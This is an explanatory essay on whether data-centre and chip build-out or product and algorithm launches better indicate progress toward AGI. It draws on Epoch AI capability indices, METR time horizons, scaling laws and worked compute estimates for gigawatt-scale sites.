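# Whether AI infrastructure or product launches better indicate progress toward AGI

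## What the indicators measure and how to judge them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could do most of the intellectual work people do. Estimates of when it will arrive differ by decades, so forecasters track indicators of progress. Some follow infrastructure, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that companies install for AI. Others follow product launches, the research methods behind the products, or models' test scores. These measures can easily diverge. A company can open an enormous data centre in a year when its models barely improve, or launch a popular product with no new abilities.

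A forecaster who relies on the wrong indicator will misjudge when AGI will arrive. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, an essay from around the start of 2025, ranks that timing first among the questions underlying disputes over AI policy. Its method is worth borrowing. It describes a slow scenario, in which AI has had no drastic effect by 2035, and a fast one, in which AGI could arrive around the end of 2028 at the earliest, then looks for indicators that would differ between them along the way. An indicator that would be the same in both scenarios doesn't help distinguish them, even if its value is large.

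Forecasters also disagree on what counts as AGI. That essay defines it as AI that can replace humans, at a competitive cost, in more than 95% of economic activity, including jobs that do not exist yet. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* requires only that AI could replace most workers, or at least most remote workers. A system that could do every desk job would meet the remote-work definition but not the 95% one, which also covers jobs like plumbing and nursing. Others use the term even more loosely. Ethan Mollick, a business professor, called Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI or "jagged AGI", as the AI blogger thezvi reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

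It is easier to agree on what counts as progress toward AGI than on what counts as AGI. Progress here means growth in the general abilities of AI systems (reasoning, carrying out long tasks, doing research). Extra features and users do not count by themselves. The launch of Fable 5.2 in November 2026 brought some changes that count and some that don't. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, the model was cheaper than Fable 5.1 and up to 30% faster. Customers like these improvements, but they have little to do with AGI. Forecasters should care about the kind of gain it made on a test of long coding tasks, where it scored 69.9% and Fable 5.1 had scored 56.3%.

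### From money to a model, and back to money

The first infrastructure indicator is capital expenditure, or capex, which is the money a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. The biggest spenders are the hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet that run very large data centres. Their spending buys compute, the computing power used to develop or run AI. Analysts measure compute in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in chips. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often convert chip counts into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power.

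Outsiders can see this part of the chain fairly well. Budgets appear in company accounts, building sites appear in planning files and satellite photographs, and analysts can estimate chip sales each quarter. For instance, by 4 November 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute, had estimated on its *AI scaling* page that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs (the AI chips it makes with Google) in the third quarter, or 2 million H100-equivalents.

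The time between commitment and a working site varies by project, but for the largest it is commonly a year or more. One sign of this is that Epoch can identify major sites more than a year ahead. In June 2026 posts that appear in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Epoch expected no data centre to have meaningfully more capacity than xAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It could already name projects, including a QTS site in Cedar Rapids, that it expected to bring the record back to trend in late 2027 or early 2028.

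Outsiders can see much less of what happens once the chips are running. Researchers use some of the compute for experiments to decide which ideas to try in a full training run. That run has two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a very large body of data, mostly text and code, one piece at a time. Post-training then brings out or adds abilities. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens behaviour that scored well. A big run usually takes months, and companies seldom announce when one starts or finishes.

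METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, got a rare look at this stage by examining Anthropic's internal research for 11 weeks. Its report of 5 November 2026 lists three unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. So Anthropic was completing a new model every month or two, and the public learned of all three in November.

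Internal use can begin almost as soon as a model is ready, so staff can use it to work on the next model while customers still have the previous one. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the Mythos 5.2 model that Anthropic released in November is a variant of Model 3, which makes the gap between the end of training and release about two to three months. Part of that time is spent on testing, some of it by outside bodies. The released version may also differ from the internal one. METR had tested an early version of Model 3 that was stronger at AI research than the version customers got.

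For other models, an outsider can set a rough upper limit on the gap between the end of training and release, because training cannot have ended before the knowledge cutoff, the date at which the training data stop. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* page gives a cutoff of April 2026 for OpenAI's model, which came out in September, so the gap was at most five months. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives a cutoff of May 2026 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which came out in late July. Two or three months looks typical, though the evidence is limited.

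Revenue begins on the day of release, through subscriptions and fees for each unit of text processed, and grows as long as customers keep finding uses. Outsiders know a private company's revenue only from its own statements and leaks, until it lists its shares and has to publish accounts, as Anthropic was preparing to do in November 2026. Running a trained model to answer customers, called inference, also takes compute. Revenue and money from investors who expect more of it pay for the next round of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

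The whole process, from committing money to a new data centre to releasing a new model to customers, might take about two years. But a data centre can also earn revenue from its first day by running existing models. Spending can therefore lead to revenue without producing a new model, which is one reason neither spending nor revenue is a clean measure of AI ability.

### Two yardsticks for ability

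A forecaster needs a separate measure of progress to judge whether chips or launches predict it. A single benchmark (a standard test for AI models) is a poor measure over long periods, because models soon score close to 100% and the harder test that replaces it has a different scale.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by joining many benchmarks together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They give every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and they suppose that

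score = σ(α(C − D)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Take a benchmark with a slope of 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. One unit of extra capability lifts the score to 73%, and three units lift it to 95%, after which the test can hardly separate that model from a better one. A computer then finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores at once, which in the original paper meant 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that never sat the same test become comparable through others that overlap with both. The method treats ability as a single number, which Ho and colleagues admit is not really true. They adopted it as the simplest thing that might work.

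The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at about 126 in March 2023, o1 at 143 in December 2024, GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 at 162 in June 2026. GPT-6 Astra set a new record of 166 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math* page. Epoch refits the whole index whenever new results come in, so the scores change slightly. Other editions put GPT-4 at 125.8 and Astra at 167. A one-point difference between two models therefore means little.

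The rate at which scores rise is more useful than any single score. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before they answer), compared with 6 points a year for models without that training. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024, a few months before the first reasoning models came out. Forecasters who favour compute and those who favour new methods both have to explain this acceleration.

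The other yardstick is METR's time horizon. METR measures how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, which range from a few seconds to many hours, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The horizon is in human time, so a model with a four-hour horizon may finish a four-hour task in minutes. The horizon also depends heavily on the success rate required. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that, on the set of tasks METR was using then, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%.

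METR estimates GPT-4's time horizon at about 3.5 minutes. In May 2026, it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with an estimate of "at least 16 hours". METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the series gives only a lower bound for the strongest models.

The two measures mostly agree. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score accounted for about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons. When the index launched, Epoch AI estimated that five ECI points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double nearly three times a year, or about every four months. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated measures would be, because both depend on tasks that somebody can score.

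Both also depend on which models the testers can access. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that the company's pace had hardly changed apart from one jump at Mythos. METR, which also had access to the unreleased models, estimated that growth on Anthropic's own version of the ECI since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

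### Five tests for an indicator

Building permits are a good early indicator of home construction. Someone who wants to predict how many new homes a town will have next year can count the permits it issues now.

A leading indicator must change before the outcome it predicts. Building permits do, because a builder needs one before work starts and the house may take most of a year to finish. A count of installed front doors would be far more accurate but almost useless, because by then the houses are done.

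Building permits also track housing completions closely, which is a separate strength from being early. Most permits turn into houses, but some builders go bust and others leave the plot empty when interest rates rise. Comparing past permits with past completions, including those from bad years, shows how many become houses. Earlier indicators tend to track outcomes less closely because every extra month leaves more time for something to go wrong. A model in internal use is very near to a finished model, much nearer than money that a company has promised to a data centre.

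Anybody can look up permits, but the public can't check much of the best evidence about AI. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries a post in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that outsiders struggle to get a strong sense of the rate of progress because most research happens inside the leading laboratories. METR's visit only partly solved this problem. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to take some of the conclusions on trust.

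Permits are also expensive to fake, because a builder pays for drawings, fees and usually the land, whereas a press release about a new suburb costs almost nothing. A working data centre is even more expensive to fake. Test scores are harder to fake than a press release but easier than a data centre. Developers can tune a model to do well on particular benchmarks, and Epoch AI warns that its index may overrate some models for this reason.

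Finally, a permit is specific because it lists an address and a number of dwellings. Timber sales also rise before houses appear, but they rise for fences and sheds too. Capex has a somewhat similar problem. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* includes continued geometric growth in data-centre spending among its signs of fast progress, because it reflects both the resources available and the confidence of the big companies. That is reasonable, but the same data centre can be used for experiments, a training run or inference for existing customers, and we cannot tell which from the total spent.

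How much weight each test deserves depends on what is being estimated. For a forecast of AI capability in 2029, an indicator's earliness matters most, and it can track capability somewhat loosely. For an estimate of capability this month, earliness has no value, and almost all the weight should go to how closely the indicator tracks capability.

### Four views

Forecasters who favour infrastructure think chips and power on order are the best guide to what models will do, because ability has closely followed compute along fitted curves called scaling laws. Those who favour algorithms reply that training methods determine how much ability a given amount of compute yields, and that a new method can change the pace of progress without new data centres. A third group watches products, because customers who pay to use a model for real work will find out what it can and cannot do. A fourth group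 prefers to measure models directly rather than rely on proxies, and to include unreleased models where laboratories allow it.

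## The case for watching infrastructure

The argument for watching infrastructure has four steps:

1. AI systems become more capable when developers use more compute.
2. Very large amounts of compute require physical plant: chips, buildings, cooling equipment and electricity.
3. Plant on that scale takes years to finish, costs too much to be a bluff and is too big to hide.
4. So anyone who watches the construction can tell early what AI developers will be able to do.

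Different people have argued for different parts of this case. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued from history for the first step, the link between compute and ability, in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had tried to build human knowledge of the problem into their programs, but simpler programs that searched or learned on faster computers did better. Sutton concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", a sentence that Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* quotes. He was advising researchers on which methods to pursue, so the essay supports only the first step.

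Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, turned the idea into a forecast in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He measured progress in tenfold increases in effective compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency (the factor by which improved methods reduce the compute needed for a given result). He extended the trend to a trillion-dollar cluster of chips drawing 100 gigawatts by about 2030.

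*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, also begins with infrastructure. A fictional company builds data centres that can carry out a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP, then uses the resulting model for AI research. After that, automated research speeds up progress more than construction does. If the scenario is right, satellite photographs of data centres will become a less and less reliable guide to progress as it unfolds.

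Epoch AI makes the most cautious version of this case. *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, notes that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown four to five times a year since 2010. If that growth continued, the largest models of 2030 would use about 1,000 times the compute of the leading models at the time of writing, on clusters costing around $200 billion each. Epoch AI looked at chips, power, money and data and found no single compelling reason why this could not happen.

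### Why more compute gives better models

The best evidence for the first step comes from scaling laws, which relate a model's prediction error to its size and its training data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known one in 2022, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, recorded how well each predicted text, and fitted this formula:

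L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). N is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable numbers. D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the error that would remain even with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A, B, a and b are constants that describe how quickly the avoidable error shrinks as the model and the dataset grow. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, a at 0.34 and b at 0.28.

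Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a model with N parameters trained on D tokens needs roughly 6 × N × D FLOP. A developer with a fixed compute budget can use it for a bigger model or for more data, and the best split turned out to be about 20 tokens per parameter.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their result by building Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. If the developers had ten times the compute and increased the model and the data by the same factor, the loss would fall to about 1.86. Another tenfold increase would lower it to about 1.81. Each tenfold increase removes a little under 30% of the remaining avoidable error, so the gains are dependable but shrink. Developers who want steady improvement therefore keep needing budgets several times larger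 than their last ones.

A forecaster who knows how much compute a planned data centre will supply can estimate the loss of a model trained there before construction begins. The constants used in the estimate depend on the training text and method, and Epoch AI's reanalysis of the same experiments produced noticeably different values. But the general pattern, that loss falls smoothly as compute increases over a very wide range, has held up well.

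A lower loss is useful only for the abilities that come with it, and the formula has no term for any particular ability. If the loss falls from 1.94 to 1.86, you can't tell whether the model can now find a bug in a large program or do a company's accounts. The formula also covers only pretraining, and much of the recent improvement has come from reinforcement learning afterwards.

Epoch AI fills this gap with a second regularity. Once models begin to make real progress on a task as compute grows, their scores on it usually keep rising predictably. A forecaster can therefore extrapolate benchmarks on which models have started to improve, but not those on which they still score close to zero. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) makes a similar division. It treats the growth of compute as fairly easy to forecast, because its causes have been steady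 for a decade. Each year, better hardware has increased compute per dollar about 1.5 times and investment has grown about 2.5 times, so total compute has grown nearly fourfold. The paper treats the effect of compute on ability as much harder to forecast. It describes scaling laws as highly predictive over limited ranges, but says simple ones sometimes break down.

Reasoning models raised scores sharply in 2024 and 2025 without a new generation of data centres, so a critic could credit algorithms instead of infrastructure. Epoch AI argues that the most important algorithmic inventions, such as the transformer (the design behind modern language models), are ways of putting more compute to good use, and that researchers may need a lot of compute to develop them. Many researchers had expected that models would need to use more compute on each answer, and reinforcement learning for reasoning began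 to work only once the underlying models were big enough. Using more compute for reinforcement learning also improves results.

I find this reply about half convincing. Forecasters shouldn't count every good algorithm as a success for compute, because then no evidence could count against the theory. But the reply explains why infrastructure might remain informative when methods change. If each new method can use more chips, the companies with more chips will get more out of it.

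### From a gigawatt to a training run

The second step says that large amounts of compute require large plants. A worked example shows how much a single plant can do.

Suppose a data centre has a gigawatt (GW) of power, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. An Nvidia H100 chip draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates that a whole site needs roughly twice as much power as its chips, because the servers, network and cooling use electricity too. Each H100 therefore needs 1.4 kilowatts of site power, and the data centre can run about 700,000 of them.

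In 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training in the years around GPT-4, an H100 can perform at most about 989 trillion operations a second. Chips never reach that speed in a real training run, because they spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Forty percent of the maximum is a reasonable assumption; Meta reported between 38% and 43% for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. A run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds, so the total is

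700,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

OpenAI has never published GPT-4's training compute, but outside estimates are around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The gigawatt site could therefore support a training run about 120 times larger. For comparison, GPT-4 took about 65 times as much compute as GPT-3.

The power assumption is reasonably accurate. Epoch AI's *Methodology* multiplies chip power by 1.74 to cover all the computing equipment, then by 1.2 to 1.4 to cover cooling and other losses. With those factors, an H100 needs between 1.46 and 1.71 kilowatts, which would lower the result by at most about a sixth.

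Numerical precision matters more. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 can process twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. That would double the total to 4.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, though the real gain is usually smaller because some steps still need more precision. Epoch AI's counts of H100-equivalents are based on the 8-bit speed, so multiplying them by the 16-bit speed gives half the correct total.

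Newer chips raise the result again because they do more computation per watt. In late November 2026, Epoch AI credited OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with 1.02 million H100-equivalents on 824 megawatts, or about 1.24 million per gigawatt. Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which runs Amazon's own chips for Anthropic, had 818,000 on 1,037 megawatts, or about 790,000 per gigawatt.

| Chips filling 1 GW | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 100 days at 40% | Multiple of GPT-4 |
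|---|---|---|---|
| H100s, 16-bit | 700,000 | 2.4 × 10²⁷ | 120 |
| H100s, 8-bit | 700,000 | 4.8 × 10²⁷ | 240 |
| As at New Carlisle, 8-bit | 790,000 | 5.4 × 10²⁷ | 270 |
| As at Abilene, 8-bit | 1.24 million | 8.5 × 10²⁷ | 420 |

The two rows for real sites count only the power that reaches the computing equipment, so a gigawatt drawn from the grid would yield about 17% to 29% less than they show. Even so, the same amount of electricity can support training runs that differ by a factor of about 2.5 to 3. A headline about a new gigawatt site is consistent with all of them, so it is worth finding out which type of chip the site uses.

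The example also assumes that the whole site trains one model for over three months, though owners often plan other uses for it. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* warns that a site may run many jobs at once or divide its chips among several users. So such a site could perform 8.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but an actual training run there might use much less.

### What outsiders can see

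Developers have mostly stopped publishing how much compute went into each model, which makes it hard for forecasters to track that figure instead of data centres. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) note that the record for the largest recent runs consists mostly of informal guesses. The 90% interval for annual growth in compute between 2022 and 2024 runs from 1.5 times to 11.8 times, which is so wide that it is almost useless. Data centres are easier to measure because satellites can photograph them.

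Epoch AI finds sites through company announcements, local news, social media and sometimes luck. While looking for one of Meta's buildings in Ohio, its researchers came across new Microsoft and Amazon sites nearby. After finding a site, they buy satellite photographs of it, including some taken to order. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellite are too blurry to show machinery, but they do show when builders clear the land and put on the roofs.

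Backup generators in rows, an electrical substation and extensive cooling equipment distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. The site gives off so much heat that cooling units usually cover the roof or surround the walls. Epoch AI uses these units to estimate how much power the computing equipment draws. It counts the units and the fans on each, measures the width of the fans, and compares them with manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of products. This gives the amount of heat the site can remove. Almost all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, so dividing that amount by an allowance for other sources of heat gives the power of the computing equipment. If nobody has revealed which chips are inside, Epoch AI infers them from the owner's recent purchases.

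At a Google site in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and their model estimated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow listed in a permit for the building implies almost exactly the same capacity. Developers usually have to apply for an air-quality permit too, because diesel backup generators pollute the air, and the application may contain blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name.

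Estimating a site's power from its visible cooling equipment can go wrong. Epoch AI first mistook the condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers, and so estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a building far too small to use that much. The method doesn't work on standard Amazon data centres, which have no visible fans. Overall, Epoch AI expects its estimate of a site's power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time.

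Revisions can change the ranking, too. In June 2026 Epoch AI listed Meta's Prometheus as the largest site, with about 760,000 H100-equivalents. Its late-November list of the five largest sites omitted Prometheus, although the fifth had only 637,000. Epoch AI had evidently lowered its estimate or changed which buildings it counted in the site. I wouldn't put much weight on which company has the largest site in a given month.

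The database's coverage has grown quickly. When Epoch AI launched it in late 2025, it covered 13 large American sites with about 15% of the world's AI compute (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*). By 6 November 2026, Epoch AI estimated its coverage at 45%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 78%. Later that month, the database included 96 sites with 15.1 gigawatts of computing equipment. Few of the missing sites are probably very large, because Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first, but many smaller ones could add up to a lot of compute.

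GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the tracked projects take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest have gone from empty land to operation in under two years. Since the database includes planned sites only after construction has started, it gives two to three years' warning at most.

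A data centre's high cost suggests that a company is serious about building it, but most of the money is spent shortly before the site opens. Epoch AI puts the capital cost at about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing power, with $12 billion for land, buildings and utilities and $26 billion for servers and networking. It assumes that only about three months pass between the sale of a chip and its use. A company that has cleared a field and put up a shell has therefore spent real money, but it can still postpone most of the bill. The signs that appear two years ahead reflect only the smaller part of the spending. Chip orders can give earlier evidence of the rest, when a company or its supplier discloses them.

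### How fast capacity was growing in late 2026

Epoch AI tracks growth in three ways, and the rates are different enough that it is worth keeping them apart.

| Quantity | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, worldwide | Since 2024 | 9 months | 2.5 times |
| Computing power of the largest single site | Since August 2024 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
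| Power capacity of the largest single site | Since mid-2024 | 10 months | 2.3 times |

Chip sales are the broadest measure. Epoch AI's *AI chips* dates the finding to 29 October 2026. Growth was much faster in 2023, at roughly six times a year, when the first ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for H100s. There are signs of a further slowdown since then, but Epoch AI considers them statistically insignificant and says they may reflect a pause between generations of chips. Nvidia had not yet reported any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July.

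The growth rate for the largest site rests on only ten record-setting observations. When Epoch AI varied the data at random to reflect errors in dates and capacities, the rate ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year. Capacity at the largest site has still grown about elevenfold since the start. Colossus 1, Elon Musk's first giant data centre in Memphis, had about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, and Colossus 2, the record holder in November 2026, had 1.1 million.

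Power at the largest site grew more slowly than compute because chips improved. Dividing 3.3 by 2.3 suggests that the largest site got about 1.4 times more computing power from each watt every year. Tracking only megawatts would have missed that part of the growth. Compute has also grown faster recently than in the past. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading machines doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025, which is slower than the recent pace, though the two datasets define a machine slightly differently.

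Projects already under construction suggest the power record will grow more slowly for a while. If the ten-month doubling continued from New Carlisle's 1,037 megawatts, the record would pass 3.5 gigawatts by spring 2028, but the largest site Epoch AI expects by then is Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, at 2.3 gigawatts. The compute record has a better chance of catching up. In June Epoch AI projected 3.7 million H100-equivalents at Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana at the start of 2028. Its November estimate of Hyperion's final power was only 1.6 gigawatts, so the forecast depends on chips that do almost twice as much computing per watt as those at Abilene. New projects could still raise both numbers, but not by much unless they start soon.

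Chip production also limits how long training runs can keep growing at their current rate. The compute in the largest runs has grown fourfold to fivefold a year, while worldwide chip sales have grown 2.5-fold. That can continue for some time because a single frontier run was using only about 2.5% of installed capacity when Epoch AI wrote *AI in 2030*. But at those rates one run would need every AI chip in the world by the early 2030s, and developers would run short long before that. The growth of training runs must eventually slow towards the growth of chip production. Chip sales are therefore a better guide than the record sites to the 2030s, though not to the next model.

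All these figures use an imperfect unit, the H100-equivalent, which counts the operations a chip could theoretically perform but leaves out the memory and connections that matter when a model runs long tasks. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity for running long tasks had grown 4.6 times in a year, while ordinary 8-bit compute had grown 2.6 times. Counting only H100-equivalents may therefore underestimate how much useful work the new chips can do.

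### Data as infrastructure

Training requires data as well as chips. At the scaling law's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the run of 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in the worked example would need a model with about 4.5 trillion parameters and 90 trillion tokens. If the same gigawatt powered chips like those at Abilene, the run would need about 170 trillion tokens.

Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the public stock of human text comes to about 300 trillion tokens, with an interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, after adjusting for quality and for the value of repeating some of it. On the central estimate, one long training run at a single modern site would use more than half of that text. *AI in 2030* reports that training datasets had been growing by a factor of 2.7 a year, and predicts that developers will have to rely more on images, video and synthetic data (material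 that models generate themselves).

Developers can also buy text. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's deal with News Corp could be worth more than $250 million over five years. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Although these sums are large for publishers, they are small for companies that build data centres.

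People produce labelled data by writing example answers or judging a model's answers. The work used to be fairly simple, but it increasingly needs doctors, lawyers and programmers. Reuters reported that Surge AI, which supplies such data, had revenue of more than $1 billion in 2024. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, another supplier. The data was worth less than that to Meta, since the deal also brought it Scale's chief executive and some of his staff.

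The newest kind of data is a reinforcement-learning environment, in which a model can attempt a task and receive a score. For example, an environment might contain a copy of an accounting program, a set of invoices to process, and a checker that tests whether the books balance. One good environment can produce a practically unlimited number of attempts. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. I would treat that figure as a rough guide to scale, since it comes from a discussion rather than audited spending.

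Epoch AI responds to the worry about running out of text by pointing to reasoning training, in which the model learns from its own successful attempts. The developer is in effect turning compute into data. If that works across many subjects, the shortage of text matters less and chips matter more. It works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. For tasks like managing a team or advising a patient, somebody still has to decide what a good answer looks like.

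Data pipelines meet the first half of the third step but not the second. The work starts well before the model it improves, since a company may take years to assemble experts and build thousands of environments. But it is hard for outsiders to see, because it needs no air-quality permits or cooling towers, suppliers usually sign confidentiality agreements, and developers build many environments themselves. The public learned much of what it knows about Anthropic's book collection because authors sued the company. Synthetic data is even harder to spot because its cost is counted as spending on compute.

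Spending is not much of a guide either. A billion dollars a year on environments might change what a model can do, yet Anthropic spent almost ten times as much on compute in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A single quarter's growth in chip spending could easily hide a doubling of its data budget. Job advertisements for expert annotators and their employers' revenue give some hints about which skills developers want next, and I suspect forecasters underuse them.

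### What this view concedes

Infrastructure measures what developers could do, but doesn't show what they will choose to do. Companies often keep secret who rents a site and how much of it they use, and a large share of the chips may serve existing customers. Projects also run late or lose their financing. Compute estimates still have some value, but they are closer to a ceiling than a prediction.

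A better method can raise the ceiling by getting more out of the same chips. Epoch AI accepts that abilities could improve faster than it predicts if compute isn't the bottleneck, and that algorithmic breakthroughs are inherently hard to foresee. Reasoning models remain a difficult case for its view, even after the reply above. A person who had counted every chip in the world in early 2024 could have estimated well how much compute developers would have at the end of the year, but would have had very little idea that their models were about to become so much better at mathematics.

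A more recent example is mathematical proof. *AI in 2030* listed independently proving a substantial new theorem as a task on which scaling had so far brought little improvement, so its method could not predict when models would manage it. By 2026, Genewein and colleagues included a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and hundreds of other mathematical manuscripts among the work AI systems had produced. Some of those results may contain errors, but the ability plainly arrived sooner than anyone could have predicted from the growth of data centres.

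Predicting AGI from compute is harder still. Epoch AI says that extrapolating compute does not tell us when AI will match skilled people at every cognitive task. Nobody knows how much more scaling that would take, or whether it also needs new ideas, and existing benchmarks may leave out the tasks that are hardest for models. Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* give dates anyway, and those forecasts need their own track record to support them. If you know that a company will have ten times more compute in 2028, you know something important about that year, but you still have to guess whether that is enough for AGI.

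## The case for watching algorithms

Two companies with identical data centres can produce very different models if one has better algorithms, meaning a better model design or a better way of training it. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Sara Hooker (2024) argues that algorithms determine how much improvement each unit of compute produces, and that this rate matters most to the pace of progress. If she is right, a new data centre shows how much a company can invest, but not how much progress the investment will produce.

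Discovering good methods can also take little compute. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used in the papers that introduced them. About half needed no more compute than GPT-2's training run, and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100s. All the experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, too little computing to detect by satellite. A single H100 running at 40% of its 16-bit speed could repeat them in 28 hours.

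These figures understate how much compute research needs, because they leave out failed experiments and everything that closed laboratories don't publish. Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the requirement also grew about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, so the search for better methods now needs large data centres. But looking at those data centres doesn't reveal what the experiments have found.

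### GPT-5's smaller training run

Until 2025, each whole-numbered GPT model used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, seemed to continue this trend, using about ten times GPT-4's compute, or around 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The engineer Glenn Lockwood's notes, *GPT 4.5*, quote OpenAI's chief system architect as saying that no single cluster had enough chips, so the company had to train across several.

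OpenAI then released GPT-5 in August. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that the old trend would have required about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining. Someone watching data centres would have expected at least a larger run than GPT-4.5's, because OpenAI had more chips than ever. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that the run was very likely smaller, although OpenAI has not published the numbers. But GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search.

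According to Epoch AI, developers typically used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Suppose a model costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. Tripling the pretraining would add $400 million, while tripling the post-training would add only $4 million. Around September 2024, researchers found reasoning techniques that made the extra $4 million of post-training at least as useful as the extra $400 million of pretraining.

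Epoch AI estimates that the same techniques let a developer cut pretraining roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training gives the same result as the old $200 million and $2 million, so the total falls from $202 million to $22 million. These are round numbers, not OpenAI's actual spending, and the saving varies by benchmark.

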